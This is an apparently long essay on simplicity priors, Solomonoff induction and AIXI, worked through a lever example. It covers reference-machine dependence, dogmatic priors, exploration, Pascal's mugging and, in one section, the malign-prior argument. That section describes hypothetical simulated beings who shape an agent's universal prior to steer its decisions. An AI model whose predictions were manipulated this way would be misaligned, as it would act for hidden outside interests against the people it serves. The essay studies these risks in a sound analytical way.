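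In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins $1 if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one, which is right half the time. If both coins always land heads, guessing two always wins. She can't be sure at first which program describes the game, but each result changes the weight she gives to each program.

A plan says what to do after every possible history. If V(*plan*, μ) is the total reward that a plan can expect in environment μ, the plan's expected value is

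the sum over all environments μ of 2⁻ᴷ × V(*plan*, μ),

where K is the complexity of μ. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI always follows the plan with the highest expected value, and it drops or reweights environments as evidence comes in. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the idea behind AIXI as optimal inference combined with optimal decision-making.

Legg and Hutter give an example that resembles the lever. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You try both answers over a few rounds and find that he gives you the note when you say yes and keeps it when you say no. You then keep saying yes, and in the thirteenth round he shoots you for it. Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the most intelligent answer given what you knew, although a less intelligent person who missed the pattern might have survived.

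This is right about luck, but whether yes was the best choice also depends on the stakes. If you regard being shot as a million times as bad as missing $10, yes is the best choice only if your odds against being shot are better than a million to one. If two hypotheses fit the earlier rounds equally well, the one that predicts you won't be shot must therefore be at least about 20 bits shorter than the one that predicts you will.

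The bound on mistakes is also less useful once the agent acts, because she sees only the results of the actions she takes. AIXI's programs need to produce only observations and rewards, so an agent who cares about damage a century after a press would have to assign weights to programs that describe the whole future, including what she will never see.

### The lever

Suppose the agent considers two programs for the lever, "always works" and "works three times, then harms". The second needs a counter and an extra instruction, which we'll assume make it 3 bits longer.

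The shorter program then has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, and the three good results don't change this ratio. The agent's probability that the fourth press will work is therefore 8/9, and the expected value of pressing is

4 × 8/9 − 3 = 5/9.

So she should press. If the length difference were 2 bits, her probability of success would be 4/5 and pressing would be worth 0.2. If it were 1 bit, her probability would be 2/3 and pressing would be worth −1/3. Changing the length difference by one bit can therefore reverse the decision, and that bit may depend on which reference machine she uses.

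Hutter also allows an agent to measure the length of a hypothesis given her background knowledge. If she has read in a manual that such levers have a safety catch that wears out after three uses, "works three times, then harms" may be the shorter program.

Hutter shows that after *n* identical observations, such as *n* successful presses of the lever, the universal prior gives a change a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the complexity of the number *n* itself. This probability is small for most large numbers, but it rises when *n* has a short description. After 1,024 successes, which is 2¹⁰, the agent would think the next press more likely to fail than after 1,037. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that computer experts feared 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. The bound on mistakes also limits the number of these false alarms.

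### Quick arguments for Occam's razor

A reader of the forum post *Against Occam's Razor* argued that the probability axioms alone make a weak form of Occam's razor inevitable. Probabilities over an infinite list of hypotheses must eventually shrink towards 0, as with the hypotheses about when a lever will wear out. So if the list runs from simple to complicated, extremely complicated hypotheses must get very little probability in total.

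The reader acknowledged that this holds for any order and any definition of complexity, so it doesn't single out program length. It also allows priors that nobody would call simplicity priors. An agent could give "always works" a probability of 0.001 and "works three times, then harms" a probability of 0.1, as long as her probabilities eventually shrink further down the list. The post's author replied that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those can be "arbitrarily un-Occamian".

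Another reader argued that complicated hypotheses are less probable because each additional claim means multiplying by another probability. This is correct when the more complicated hypothesis includes everything the simpler one claims. For example, "the lever has a spring and a magnet" cannot be more probable than "the lever has a spring". But "works three times, then harms" contradicts "always works", so we can't use the multiplication rule to tell which is more probable.

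The post instead attributes the razor's popularity to simple models being easier to build and use. That is a good reason to work with simple models, but another reader pointed out that which model to use is a separate question from how probable each one is. An engineer may use Newton's theory of gravity while knowing that it is false. An agent deciding whether to press the lever needs the probability that it will do harm, and she can't learn that from how easy a hypothesis is to work with.

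### Indifference over strings of bits

A more serious argument derives the universal prior from the principle of indifference. Suppose we lengthen every program to 10 bits by adding arbitrary bits that the machine ignores. A program that needs 3 bits then has 2⁷ = 128 versions among the 1,024 possible strings, and one that needs 6 bits has 2⁴ = 16. If every string is equally likely, the shorter program gets 1/8 and the longer one 1/64, which are the universal prior's weights of 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁶. Counting strings therefore favors short programs without any assumption that the world is simple.

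Sunehag and Hutter build on this idea to derive Solomonoff's method from four requirements. The agent must predict by choosing a program, make consistent choices between bets, be indifferent between possible bits at the start, and keep the same relative confidence in hypotheses that the evidence does not rule out.

Indifference over sequences of results made learning impossible, but indifference over programs permits it, because many more of the lengthened programs produce a given simple sequence than a given irregular one. Whether the derivation supports Occam's razor therefore depends on why we should be indifferent over programs instead of results. The choice of representation changes the probabilities. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a carrot has probability 1/2 if the codes for the three items are 0, 10 and 11, but 1/3 if the code has three letters and each item gets one. They choose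 universal representations, which can imitate every other computable code, but many representations are universal.

Hutter has a partial answer to the problem of partitions. Suppose a short program translates a description of a cube by its edge into one by its volume. Switching descriptions then changes each hypothesis's length by at most about the length of that program, so the hypothesis's weight changes by no more than a constant factor. Indifference over continuous quantities offers no guarantee this strong. But if the program is 10 bits long, the factor could be as large as 1,024, and in the lever example a factor of three is enough to change the decision.

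Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that we can describe simplicity priors in terms of short programs and equally likely bits, but we don't have to, and their guarantees don't depend on that description. If the machine's program came from a coin that lands on 0 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 0s would have a weight of about 0.35 and the much shorter program 111 only 0.001, so weight would no longer depend on length in the usual way. Yet he shows that if we vary the reference machine, biased coins produce exactly the same family of priors as fair ones. So does any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

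If nature worked like a universal computer fed with random bits, simple results would be common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that in less powerful systems, some simple patterns occur only rarely. In one such system, a finite-state transducer, predictions based on simplicity were only 63% accurate for uniformly sampled patterns. The paper concludes that Occam's razor is still valid in these systems, but that the argument for it is somewhat weaker.

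### Indifference between theories

A preference for simplicity can also follow from indifference between whole theories, an approach Clifton sets out in *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* (2025). The top level of the hierarchy consists of theories about what fundamentally exists, and each theory contains many specific hypotheses, one for each way of setting its parameters. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, allows many different planetary orbits.

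Suppose the agent gives each of two theories a probability of 1/2. One has 10 possible settings and the other has 1,000. If she divides each theory's probability equally among its settings, each setting of the first gets 1/20 and each setting of the second gets 1/2,000.

Suppose she then collects some data, and exactly one setting of each theory predicts them. The theory with 10 settings is now 100 times as probable as the other, so its probability is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though she had no initial bias towards it. The theory with 1,000 settings does worse because it spread its probability over many results that didn't occur. If 100 of its settings had predicted the data, their total weight would have been 100/2,000 = 1/20, and the theories would have stayed equally probable. If only the larger theory had settings that predicted the data, the smaller one would have been ruled out.

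Clifton refers to Leah Henderson's discussion of this approach in the philosophy of science, in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014), and notes that Huemer used similar reasoning against sceptical theories in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016). Huemer argues that you are probably not a brain in a vat. A scientist could give such a brain almost any experiences, orderly or chaotic, so the brain-in-a-vat theory spreads its probability very thinly across possible experiences. The theory that you see ordinary objects allows far fewer experiences, and yours fit it well.

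This argument seems better than the others, since it explains why an agent should distrust a theory that could have fitted anything. But it penalises only flexibility, so a theory with complicated laws and no adjustable settings keeps its whole share of the prior. We could penalise such a theory too by treating it as one setting of a larger theory, but then we would have to say how to divide hypotheses into theories.

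Clifton raises this problem himself. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's put the Sun there. We could count these as two theories, or as two versions of one theory on which planets move along circles. Clifton isn't very worried, because he expects the reasonable ways of grouping hypotheses to constrain our conclusions a good deal, but he admits he hasn't thought about it much.

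In the lever example, how hypotheses are grouped into theories can determine what the agent concludes. Suppose that over four presses the lever either always works, always harms, or switches once between working and harming. The switch can come after the first, second or third press, and in either direction, so there are six switching hypotheses and eight in all. The agent gives each theory equal probability and divides it equally among that theory's hypotheses. After three good results, only "always works" and "works three times, then harms" remain possible.

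| How she groups the hypotheses | Prior of "always works" | Prior of "works three times, then harms" | Probability that the fourth press works | Expected value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theory containing all eight | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Two theories: constant; switching | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Three theories: always works; always harms; switching | 1/3 | 1/18 | 6/7 | 0.43 |

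She should leave the lever alone in the first case, has no preference in the second, and should press it in the third. The second grouping looks the most natural, but "always works" and "always harms" could reasonably count as separate theories about what the lever is for.

Statistical learning theory, which studies when success on examples carries over to new cases, offers a related defence of simplicity. If a rule gives wrong answers more than 10% of the time, the probability that it fits 100 independent examples is less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If a learner considers only ten rules, the probability that any rule this bad fits all the examples is below 1 in 3,700. If she considers a million, one may well fit by chance. Considering only a small set of rules therefore makes her less likely to accept a bad one, even if the truth is not simple.

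*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another paper by Sterkenburg, in which he calls an argument from this field "an honest epistemic justification" for Occam's razor. But the 2025 paper then calls the razor's broader relevance to decision making obscure. This seems fair for the lever, because the calculation would be the same for ten bizarre rules chosen in advance. The calculation also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples, which an agent doubts if it suspects that the fourth press will differ from the first three.

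### Program length and what a theory posits

People who agree that simple theories are more probable still disagree about whether program length is the right measure of simplicity. Clifton argues that it isn't, because people who prefer simple theories care about how many entities a theory posits and how uniform its laws are. Program length also depends on how someone writes the theory down in a particular language. He expects the two measures to be correlated, though.

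A program that simulates one galaxy may need only a few more bits to simulate a trillion copies of it. Measured by program length, a theory with a trillion identical galaxies is then almost as simple as a theory with one. Someone who dislikes large numbers of entities would find the larger theory far more extravagant. Program length is close to the view that only kinds of entity count, which would treat the two theories as equally simple and which many scientists might accept. But program length could penalise a theory with a single uniform law if the programming language had no convenient way to express that law.

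Defenders of Solomonoff's method can reply that it is at least precise, whereas nobody has worked out a formal measure of how much a theory posits. Clifton compares this reply to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He says program length is easy to formalise because it leaves out what the theory claims about the world.

One reader replied that we can build the entities into the reference machine. For instance, we could design a universal computer whose programs consist of a starting state and a causal law, so that theories with simple causes and laws have short programs. The same would work for any other account of what exists, if it is rich enough to support general computation. Similarly, Clifton had already suggested that the best available method might be Solomonoff's, with a language that makes it easy to describe what a theory posits.

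This would make the two measures agree, but the agent would first have to decide which entities and laws are simple, and then choose a machine that gives them short programs. A longer program for "works three times, then harms" would then reflect her view that a lasting mechanism is simpler than one that changes after three uses, so she could not cite the program's length as independent support for that view.

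## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a simplicity prior?

An agent who weights hypotheses by program length first has to choose a programming language, and that choice can decide what she does. At the lever, "always works" was 3 bits shorter than "works three times, then harms", so the fourth press had a probability of 8/9 of working. Suppose another agent uses a language in which "works three times, then harms" is the shorter program by 3 bits. She gives it 8 times the weight of "always works", so her probability that the fourth press will work is 1/9, and the expected value of pressing is

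4 × 1/9 − 3 = −23/9,

or about −2.6. She should leave the lever alone, although she has the same values and evidence as the agent who should press it, and both of them prefer short programs.

### The invariance theorem and "grue"

The usual reply to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a number *c* such that, for every string *x*,

A(*x*) ≤ B(*x*) + *c*,

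where A(*x*) and B(*x*) are the lengths of the shortest programs that print *x* on each machine. The proof is short. Since A is universal, some program makes it imitate B. Anyone who has a program for B can put the imitation program in front of it and run the result on A. The imitation program's length, *c*, is the same whatever *x* is.

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine therefore changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. This is reassuring for long sequences of predictions, but not for a single decision. In the lever example, the two agents' languages differ by only 6 bits, because one makes the harmful hypothesis 3 bits longer and the other 3 bits shorter. A program that imitates one everyday programming language in another usually takes thousands of bits, so the theorem allows far bigger reversals.

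For any finite record of observations, someone could design a universal language in which a very short program reproduces the record and then predicts whatever she likes. Requiring her to choose the language before she sees the data prevents this, but two agents who chose different languages in good faith will still disagree about the lever.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem in ordinary words in the mid-twentieth century. He called an object "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. "Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen", which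 swaps the two colors, would have to mention a date to define "green".

We can make up a similar word, "warks", for the lever. A press warks if it is one of the first three and works, or if it comes later and does harm. "Every press warks" is then a short hypothesis, while stating "every press works" in terms of warking requires an exception after the third press.

### Predicting and acting

The choice of machine matters more to an agent who acts than to one who only predicts. Suppose the agent whose probability is 1/9 watches somebody else press the lever a fourth time, and it works. She discards the hypothesis "works three times, then harms", and her language has led to only one bad prediction. If she must press the lever herself, she may decide not to and so never learn that the hypothesis is false.

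A long future can overcome a bias of this size. Suppose she will have *n* chances to press, including the fourth. If the lever always works, she can gain *n*. If it does harm, she loses 3 once and then stops. Trying it is therefore worth

*n* × 1/9 − 3 × 8/9 = (*n* − 24)/9,

so she should try it if she has more than 24 chances. But suppose one bad press would cost her 3 on every remaining occasion, whatever she did afterwards. Trying it would then be worth −23*n*/9, and a longer future would only make it worse.

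### A prior that protects itself

Leike and Hutter use a permanent penalty of this kind to prove that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, the theoretical agent that follows the best plan under a universal prior. They measure a plan's value on a scale from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (the maximum reward at every step).

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, builds what he calls a dogmatic prior from any universal prior and any plan a computer can carry out. He gives each environment a twin that behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows the plan, but gives her a reward of 0 forever once she deviates. He then moves most of the weight, say 99%, from the originals to their twins.

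While the agent follows the plan, each environment and its twin give the same probability to everything she observes, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of 99 to 1. If she departs from the plan, the twins give her nothing and the originals give her at most 1. The value of departing is therefore at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

If the plan is worth more than 0.01, she should stick to it, so she never tests the belief that makes her follow it. The plan could be to press every lever or never to touch one. Leike and Hutter compare the belief to an ideology whose followers fear hell.

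Such an agent can do very badly even though her predictions about the results of her own plan converge on the truth and her prior gives every computable environment some weight. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit. A plan that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3. An agent with a dogmatic prior for that plan would keep following it, although she could average 1/2 by tossing a coin. She would do better if she cared only about the next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards would not deter her from leaving the plan.

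The new machine is also fairly similar to the old one by the standard of the invariance theorem. With a threshold of 0.01, it needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the old machine. The old machine needs a longer program to imitate the new one, because that program has to describe the plan.

### Two more bad priors

Leike and Hutter call their prior an "indifference prior" because it makes the agent indifferent between all her plans, not because it applies the principle of indifference to hypotheses about the world.

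The construction works for an agent who cares about only a fixed number of steps, *m*. The new machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as switches, one for each step. Where a switch is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before it passes her choice to the old machine. Every row of switches has the same length, so each gets the same weight. At a single step, whether the agent presses the lever or leaves it alone, her choice counts as pressing under half the weight and as not pressing under the other half. If pressing was worth 5/9 on the old machine and not pressing was worth 0, both are now worth 5/18. The same happens at every step, so all plans are equally good. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer.

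A third construction stops an agent from acting at all. Hutter designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It searches through programs that output actions and estimates of their value, and it uses a program only after finding a proof that the program's estimates are never too high. Leike's thesis changes the reference machine so that, at each step, the machine also searches a little further for a contradiction in arithmetic. If the machine ever found one, it would output an estimate of 2, although the maximum value is 1.

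If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's output is the same as before. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl relies on proofs in such a system, so it can never rule out the false promise, and it approves no programs. The weights on hypotheses haven't changed, so the demand for proof causes the failure. Leike recommends simpler approximations to AIXI that don't require proofs.

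### What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

Hutter had expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". One argument was that AIXI is admissible, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that when the prior covers all computable environments, every plan is admissible, so admissibility rules out none of them. For any plan, some environment gives the maximum reward to agents who follow the plan and nothing to those who depart from it at a certain point.

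Another argument for AIXI was that it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is a weighted average of an agent's rewards over all environments. The weights come from a universal prior, and under some choices of that prior, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claims only that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if it starts with a bad universal prior.

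All of these priors are contrived, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce such extreme behaviour, so there is good reason not to be alarmed. But the dogmatic prior satisfies the formal definition of a universal prior, so we need some other ground for rejecting it. If we reject it as contrived, we rely on the kind of judgement that program length was supposed to replace.

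### Looking for a natural machine

One remedy is to find a machine that is natural in some objective sense. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by imagining random moves from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when one machine could imitate the other using a short program. If the proportion of time spent at each machine became stable, those proportions could serve as weights, and nobody would have to choose a machine. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of proportions exists.

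Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This would exclude a machine with a long, elaborate plan built in, but someone has to choose the standard machine. People could choose one that matches their own sense of what is simple, perhaps even the human brain, but then they could not use program length to justify that sense. The limit on the length of the imitation programs would also have to be very strict to settle the lever case, where 6 bits are enough to reverse the decision.

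An agent could also predict its rewards without modelling the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces one such agent, AIQI, which predicts the total reward following each action over a fixed number of steps. AIQI still needs a prior over reward predictors, so its designer faces a similar choice.

### Exploring anyway

We can make the agent try actions she would avoid if she followed her prior, instead of looking for a better prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike proves that the gap between this agent's expected reward and the best she could still achieve shrinks towards zero on average, whichever universal prior she started with.

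The guarantee has a serious gap, because it compares her only with "the best she could still achieve" from her present situation. If she falls into a trap she can't escape, every action is equally bad, so she counts as acting optimally. Leike adds in his thesis that an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every environment has to investigate the traps too, since any of them might contain a treasure.

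Suppose the agent with a probability of 1/9 for "always works" uses Thompson sampling. Each time she picks a hypothesis, she has a 1/9 chance of picking that one and pressing the lever. Until she presses it, she learns nothing, so her probability stays at 1/9. After 40 picks, she has about a 99% chance of having pressed it. That is fine if a bad press means a loss of 3. If a bad press would kill her, by her own estimate she has about an 88% chance of dying within those 40 picks.

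Leike shows that the average reward the agent loses by exploring also shrinks towards zero if she can always recover from her mistakes and her discounting of the future meets some minor conditions. But she needs a prior for whether she can recover, since that is itself a hypothesis about consequences. Exploring doesn't help with damage that appears a century after the press, because she won't see the result.

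### What a computer can't calculate

An agent can only approximate the universal prior, partly because there is no general method for telling whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print something. If a computer keeps running more programs for longer, its estimates of the agent's probabilities will converge, but nobody can tell in general how close they are at any given moment.

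Choosing the best action is even harder. Leike proves that no procedure of this kind is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, because it may never discover whether two actions are exactly equal in value. The agent can instead accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. She loses little expected value this way, but she may still have to wait an unknown time for an answer.

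Some programs print a few observations and then nothing more, so the agent's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers an agent who treats the missing probability as her chance of death. If 0.1 is missing after she presses the lever, valuing death at −3 instead of 0 lowers the expected value of pressing by 0.3, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

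AIXI's hypotheses also place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI treats its own policy as fixed, as if nothing in the environment could overwrite it. AIXI could learn that a lever gives shocks, but it could not properly represent a lever that rewires the agent pressing it. The paper studies a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

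### The malign-prior argument

In a 2016 blog post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior might work against the agent who uses it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version. The argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, for example, take few bits to state and produce very complicated patterns.
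2. In some of these universes, inhabitants evolve who have preferences and can plan.
3. The inhabitants realise that agents elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They can do so by controlling what happens at some place in their universe that a program reads off as its output.
5. Programs of this kind have enough total weight to affect the agent's predictions.

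Suppose the inhabitants reproduce everything an agent has observed, including three good presses of the lever, and then make whatever prediction about the fourth press will get her to do what they want. Before the fourth press, Bayes' rule gives her no reason to prefer the correct program to theirs. Their program is like the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, except that it doesn't have to specify when the change happens, because the inhabitants work that out.

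The fifth premise seems the weakest. The correct program has to specify the laws of the agent's own world and where in that world her observations come from, while the inhabitants' program has to specify their laws and where they write their output. Nobody has calculated how long either program is. If the correct program has 1,000 bits, the inhabitants' program would get 1,024 times its weight at 990 bits, but less than a thousandth of its weight at 1,010 bits.

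The inhabitants also don't know which place a program will read. If they have to guess, they will waste most of their effort on places that no short program reads. They could concentrate on places that are easy to describe, but so could the inhabitants of many other universes, who may want different things.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post, objects that the inhabitants must understand the agent's prior well enough to influence it, yet they exist only inside one of the programs the agent is running. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior takes less computing power than using it. One reader replied that such differences are common, since some methods solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. For example, someone with a fast sorting method can predict the output of a slow one without running it. But there may be no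 such shortcut for predicting the output of a very large mixture of programs.

In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano called his original post unclear. He retold the argument as a story in which our own civilisation spreads through the universe and comes to suspect that it exists only in the mind of someone thinking about the universal prior.

More recently, Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously, though with many reservations. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior gives no special weight to hypotheses on which the predictor is a computer inside the world. Wyeth thinks this mistake might allow manipulation. A reader of the post expected the argument to fail once somebody tried to state it formally,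 and pointed out that any real machine would have to use an approximation of the prior, to which the argument might not apply.

This last point seems right, but it doesn't make the approximation safe. An agent who runs only small, fast programs may exclude the inhabitants, but she may also exclude accurate models of her own world. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. If so, changing the prior may not be enough to avoid the problem.

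### Penalising computing time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. In a simple version, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that takes 2⁵⁰ times as long as another must then be 50 bits shorter to get the same weight. A computer can approximate such a prior to any chosen accuracy, because very slow programs have too little weight to matter.

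It might also weaken the malign-prior argument, because simulating a universe until its inhabitants evolve takes an enormous number of steps. But some people worry that a faster program could contain an abstract reasoner who works out what such inhabitants would want without simulating their history. A reader of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubted this, asking whether the reasoner would have to simulate the inhabitants anyway. The question seems to be open. The correct program may also be slow, if it has to compute the physics of the agent's own world.

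The speed prior also creates a problem for an agent who cares about remote consequences. Suppose one program computes everything she will observe in her lifetime and then stops, so that nothing happens after her death. Another also computes the following century, including the damage from her fourth press of the lever, and takes 1,024 times as many steps. Even if the two programs are equally long, the second gets only 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. She would press the lever and almost entirely ignore the damage, just because it takes a long time to compute, and nothing she observes could correct this.

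## Can improbable hypotheses about enormous effects take over the decision?

The speed prior can lead an agent to neglect large effects, and the universal prior can cause the opposite problem. A short program can describe an effect of any size, so an agent that uses the universal prior may base its choice entirely on extremely unlikely hypotheses about extremely large effects.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls naming this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of lives. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised number is large enough, paying him still saves a huge number of lives in expectation.

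### How the stakes outrun the prior

Suppose the stranger promises to save 10^(10^*k*) lives. A program for this hypothesis needs a fixed number of bits, *c*, to describe the world, the stranger and his powers. Encoding *k* takes about log₂ *k* more bits in binary, and about as many again to mark where the number ends. The program is then about *c* + 2 log₂ *k* bits long, so the hypothesis has a prior of about 2⁻ᶜ/*k*². The table uses *c* = 100.

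| *k* | Lives he promises to save | Prior | Prior × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.0 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 3 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 8.8 × 10⁻³² | 8.8 × 10⁹⁶⁸ |
| 4 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 4.9 × 10⁻³² | 4.9 × 10⁹⁹⁶⁸ |

When *k* is 3, paying saves about 10⁹⁶⁹ lives in expectation. The hypotheses for all values of *k* have a combined probability of only about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰, but the last column grows without limit as *k* increases.

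If the agent objects that 100 bits is too few to describe a magician from another universe, it can use a larger *c*, but the stranger can always name a larger *k*. Reducing the third row to one expected life would require a *c* of about 3,300 bits, and the fourth row would require about 33,000.

Yudkowsky emphasises that the stakes have to grow this fast to cause trouble. If the stranger promises only 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the agent can reply that his story takes more than 332 bits to describe, so its prior is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. She can't give this reply if he promises a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, because a small enough prior would require a story with far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. He regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he thinks ordinary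 hypotheses about it shouldn't cause this problem.

This problem affects decisions but not predictions. A hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻³¹ can hardly change what the agent expects to see, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. The value of an outcome has no upper limit, so an agent can predict very well under the universal prior and still be unable to choose an action.

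### De Blanc's theorem

The table covers only one family of hypotheses, but de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result about an agent who makes a single choice. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended it to agents who act and observe repeatedly, as AIXI does. The later theorem has three conditions:

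- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a computer can work out a lower limit for that probability from the environment's program. The universal prior satisfies this, because a program of *n* bits guarantees a weight of at least 2⁻ⁿ.
- Her utility, which is de Blanc's word for value, depends only on what she perceives.
- Her utility has no upper limit, and a computer can find strings of perceptions that guarantee as much of it as anyone cares to name.

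Under these conditions, the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined. If her utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, the expected utility of every plan is undefined. In both cases she can't use expected utility to choose between plans.

The proof relies on a function that grows too fast for any computer to calculate. If all programs are put in a numbered list, B(*n*) is the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before it stops. No computable function *f* can stay above B. If one did, a program could find its own place *n* in the list, compute *f*(*n*) and print a larger number. B(*n*) would then be larger than *f*(*n*), which is a contradiction.

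De Blanc converts any program that prints a number N into an environment that repeats everything the agent has observed so far and then gives her perceptions worth at least N. A computer can carry out this conversion and calculate how small the priors of the resulting environments could be. So 1 divided by the prior grows no faster than some computable function, and B exceeds every such function infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility at least as large as 1 divided by their prior. Each adds at least 1 to the agent's expected utility, so the sum does not converge.

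Further evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit everything the agent has seen. At the lever, each of them predicts the three good results.

The condition about perceptions matters more for this topic. De Blanc admits it may be his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. An agent who worries about damage a century after a press doesn't satisfy the condition.

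*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, tries to do without this condition. It imagines an agent who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. A program could contain a full record of her past observations and then run one happy human life *f*(*m*) times, where *f* grows extremely fast. Only *m* varies from program to program, so the length is a constant C plus about log₂ *m* bits, and the prior is about 2⁻ᶜ/*m*. The sum of *f*(*m*)/*m* has no limit. (Strictly, weights of 1/*m* add up to infinity themselves, so *m* needs the longer code used in the table, but *f* grows so fast that this makes no difference.)

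This argument assumes that a million identical lives are worth a million times as much as one. The lives also exist whatever the agent does, so they cancel out if she compares her options hypothesis by hypothesis, as Greaves recommends. The same is true of the rewards in De Blanc's environments, which the agent receives however she acts. But a programmer could add the condition "if she presses the lever" with only a few more bits, and the difference between pressing and not pressing would then have no finite expected value either.

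### Do opposite hypotheses cancel?

The stranger might kill 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people if she pays, instead of saving them. The two possibilities cancel if they are exactly equally probable, as they did when the passer-by was as likely to prevent a dictator as to cause one.

But if the program for killing is one bit longer, killing is half as probable as saving, so half of the expected gain remains. In the table's third row, that half is 4.4 × 10⁹⁶⁸ lives. The remainder would fall below one life only if the two probabilities agreed to about 969 digits.

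The simplicity prior and the principle of indifference conflict most sharply here. If she has no more reason to expect lives saved than lives lost, indifference requires equal probabilities. Under the universal prior, only the lengths of the programs count, and nothing guarantees that the programs for opposite effects have exactly the same total weight. She could look for a reference machine on which the weights are equal, but then she would be relying on indifference to choose the machine. At the lever, one bit could change the decision because the stakes were small and the options close, but when the stakes have no limit, any difference in weight is enough to change it.

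Once the stranger has spoken, she can't use the principle of indifference to cancel the hypothesis that he will save people against the hypothesis that he will kill them. Her evidence is no longer symmetric, so the principle doesn't require her to treat the two equally. Yudkowsky points out that someone who intends to save people is not exactly as likely to say so as someone who intends to kill them. If the stranger's promise makes saving just 1% more probable than killing, about 10⁹⁶⁷ expected lives remain after cancelling.

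She could instead ask what else the $5 might do. If she gives it to a malaria charity, a child who survives might grow up to discover the stranger's universe and rescue the same people. This seems no less likely than the stranger's story, so she has no particular reason to pay him. But then she is choosing the charity for the chance that a child it saves will discover other universes, and saving children from malaria hardly affects the calculation.

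### The problem without a mugger

The stranger only draws attention to a possibility that already existed. Suppose an agent lists the possible results of pressing the lever, from most to least probable. The list starts with results worth +1 and −3. Much further down are results in which pressing the lever pleases a powerful being who saves 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives, or offends one who kills that many people. If she plots each result's value against its probability, the values spread further apart as the probabilities shrink, so the plot looks like a funnel.

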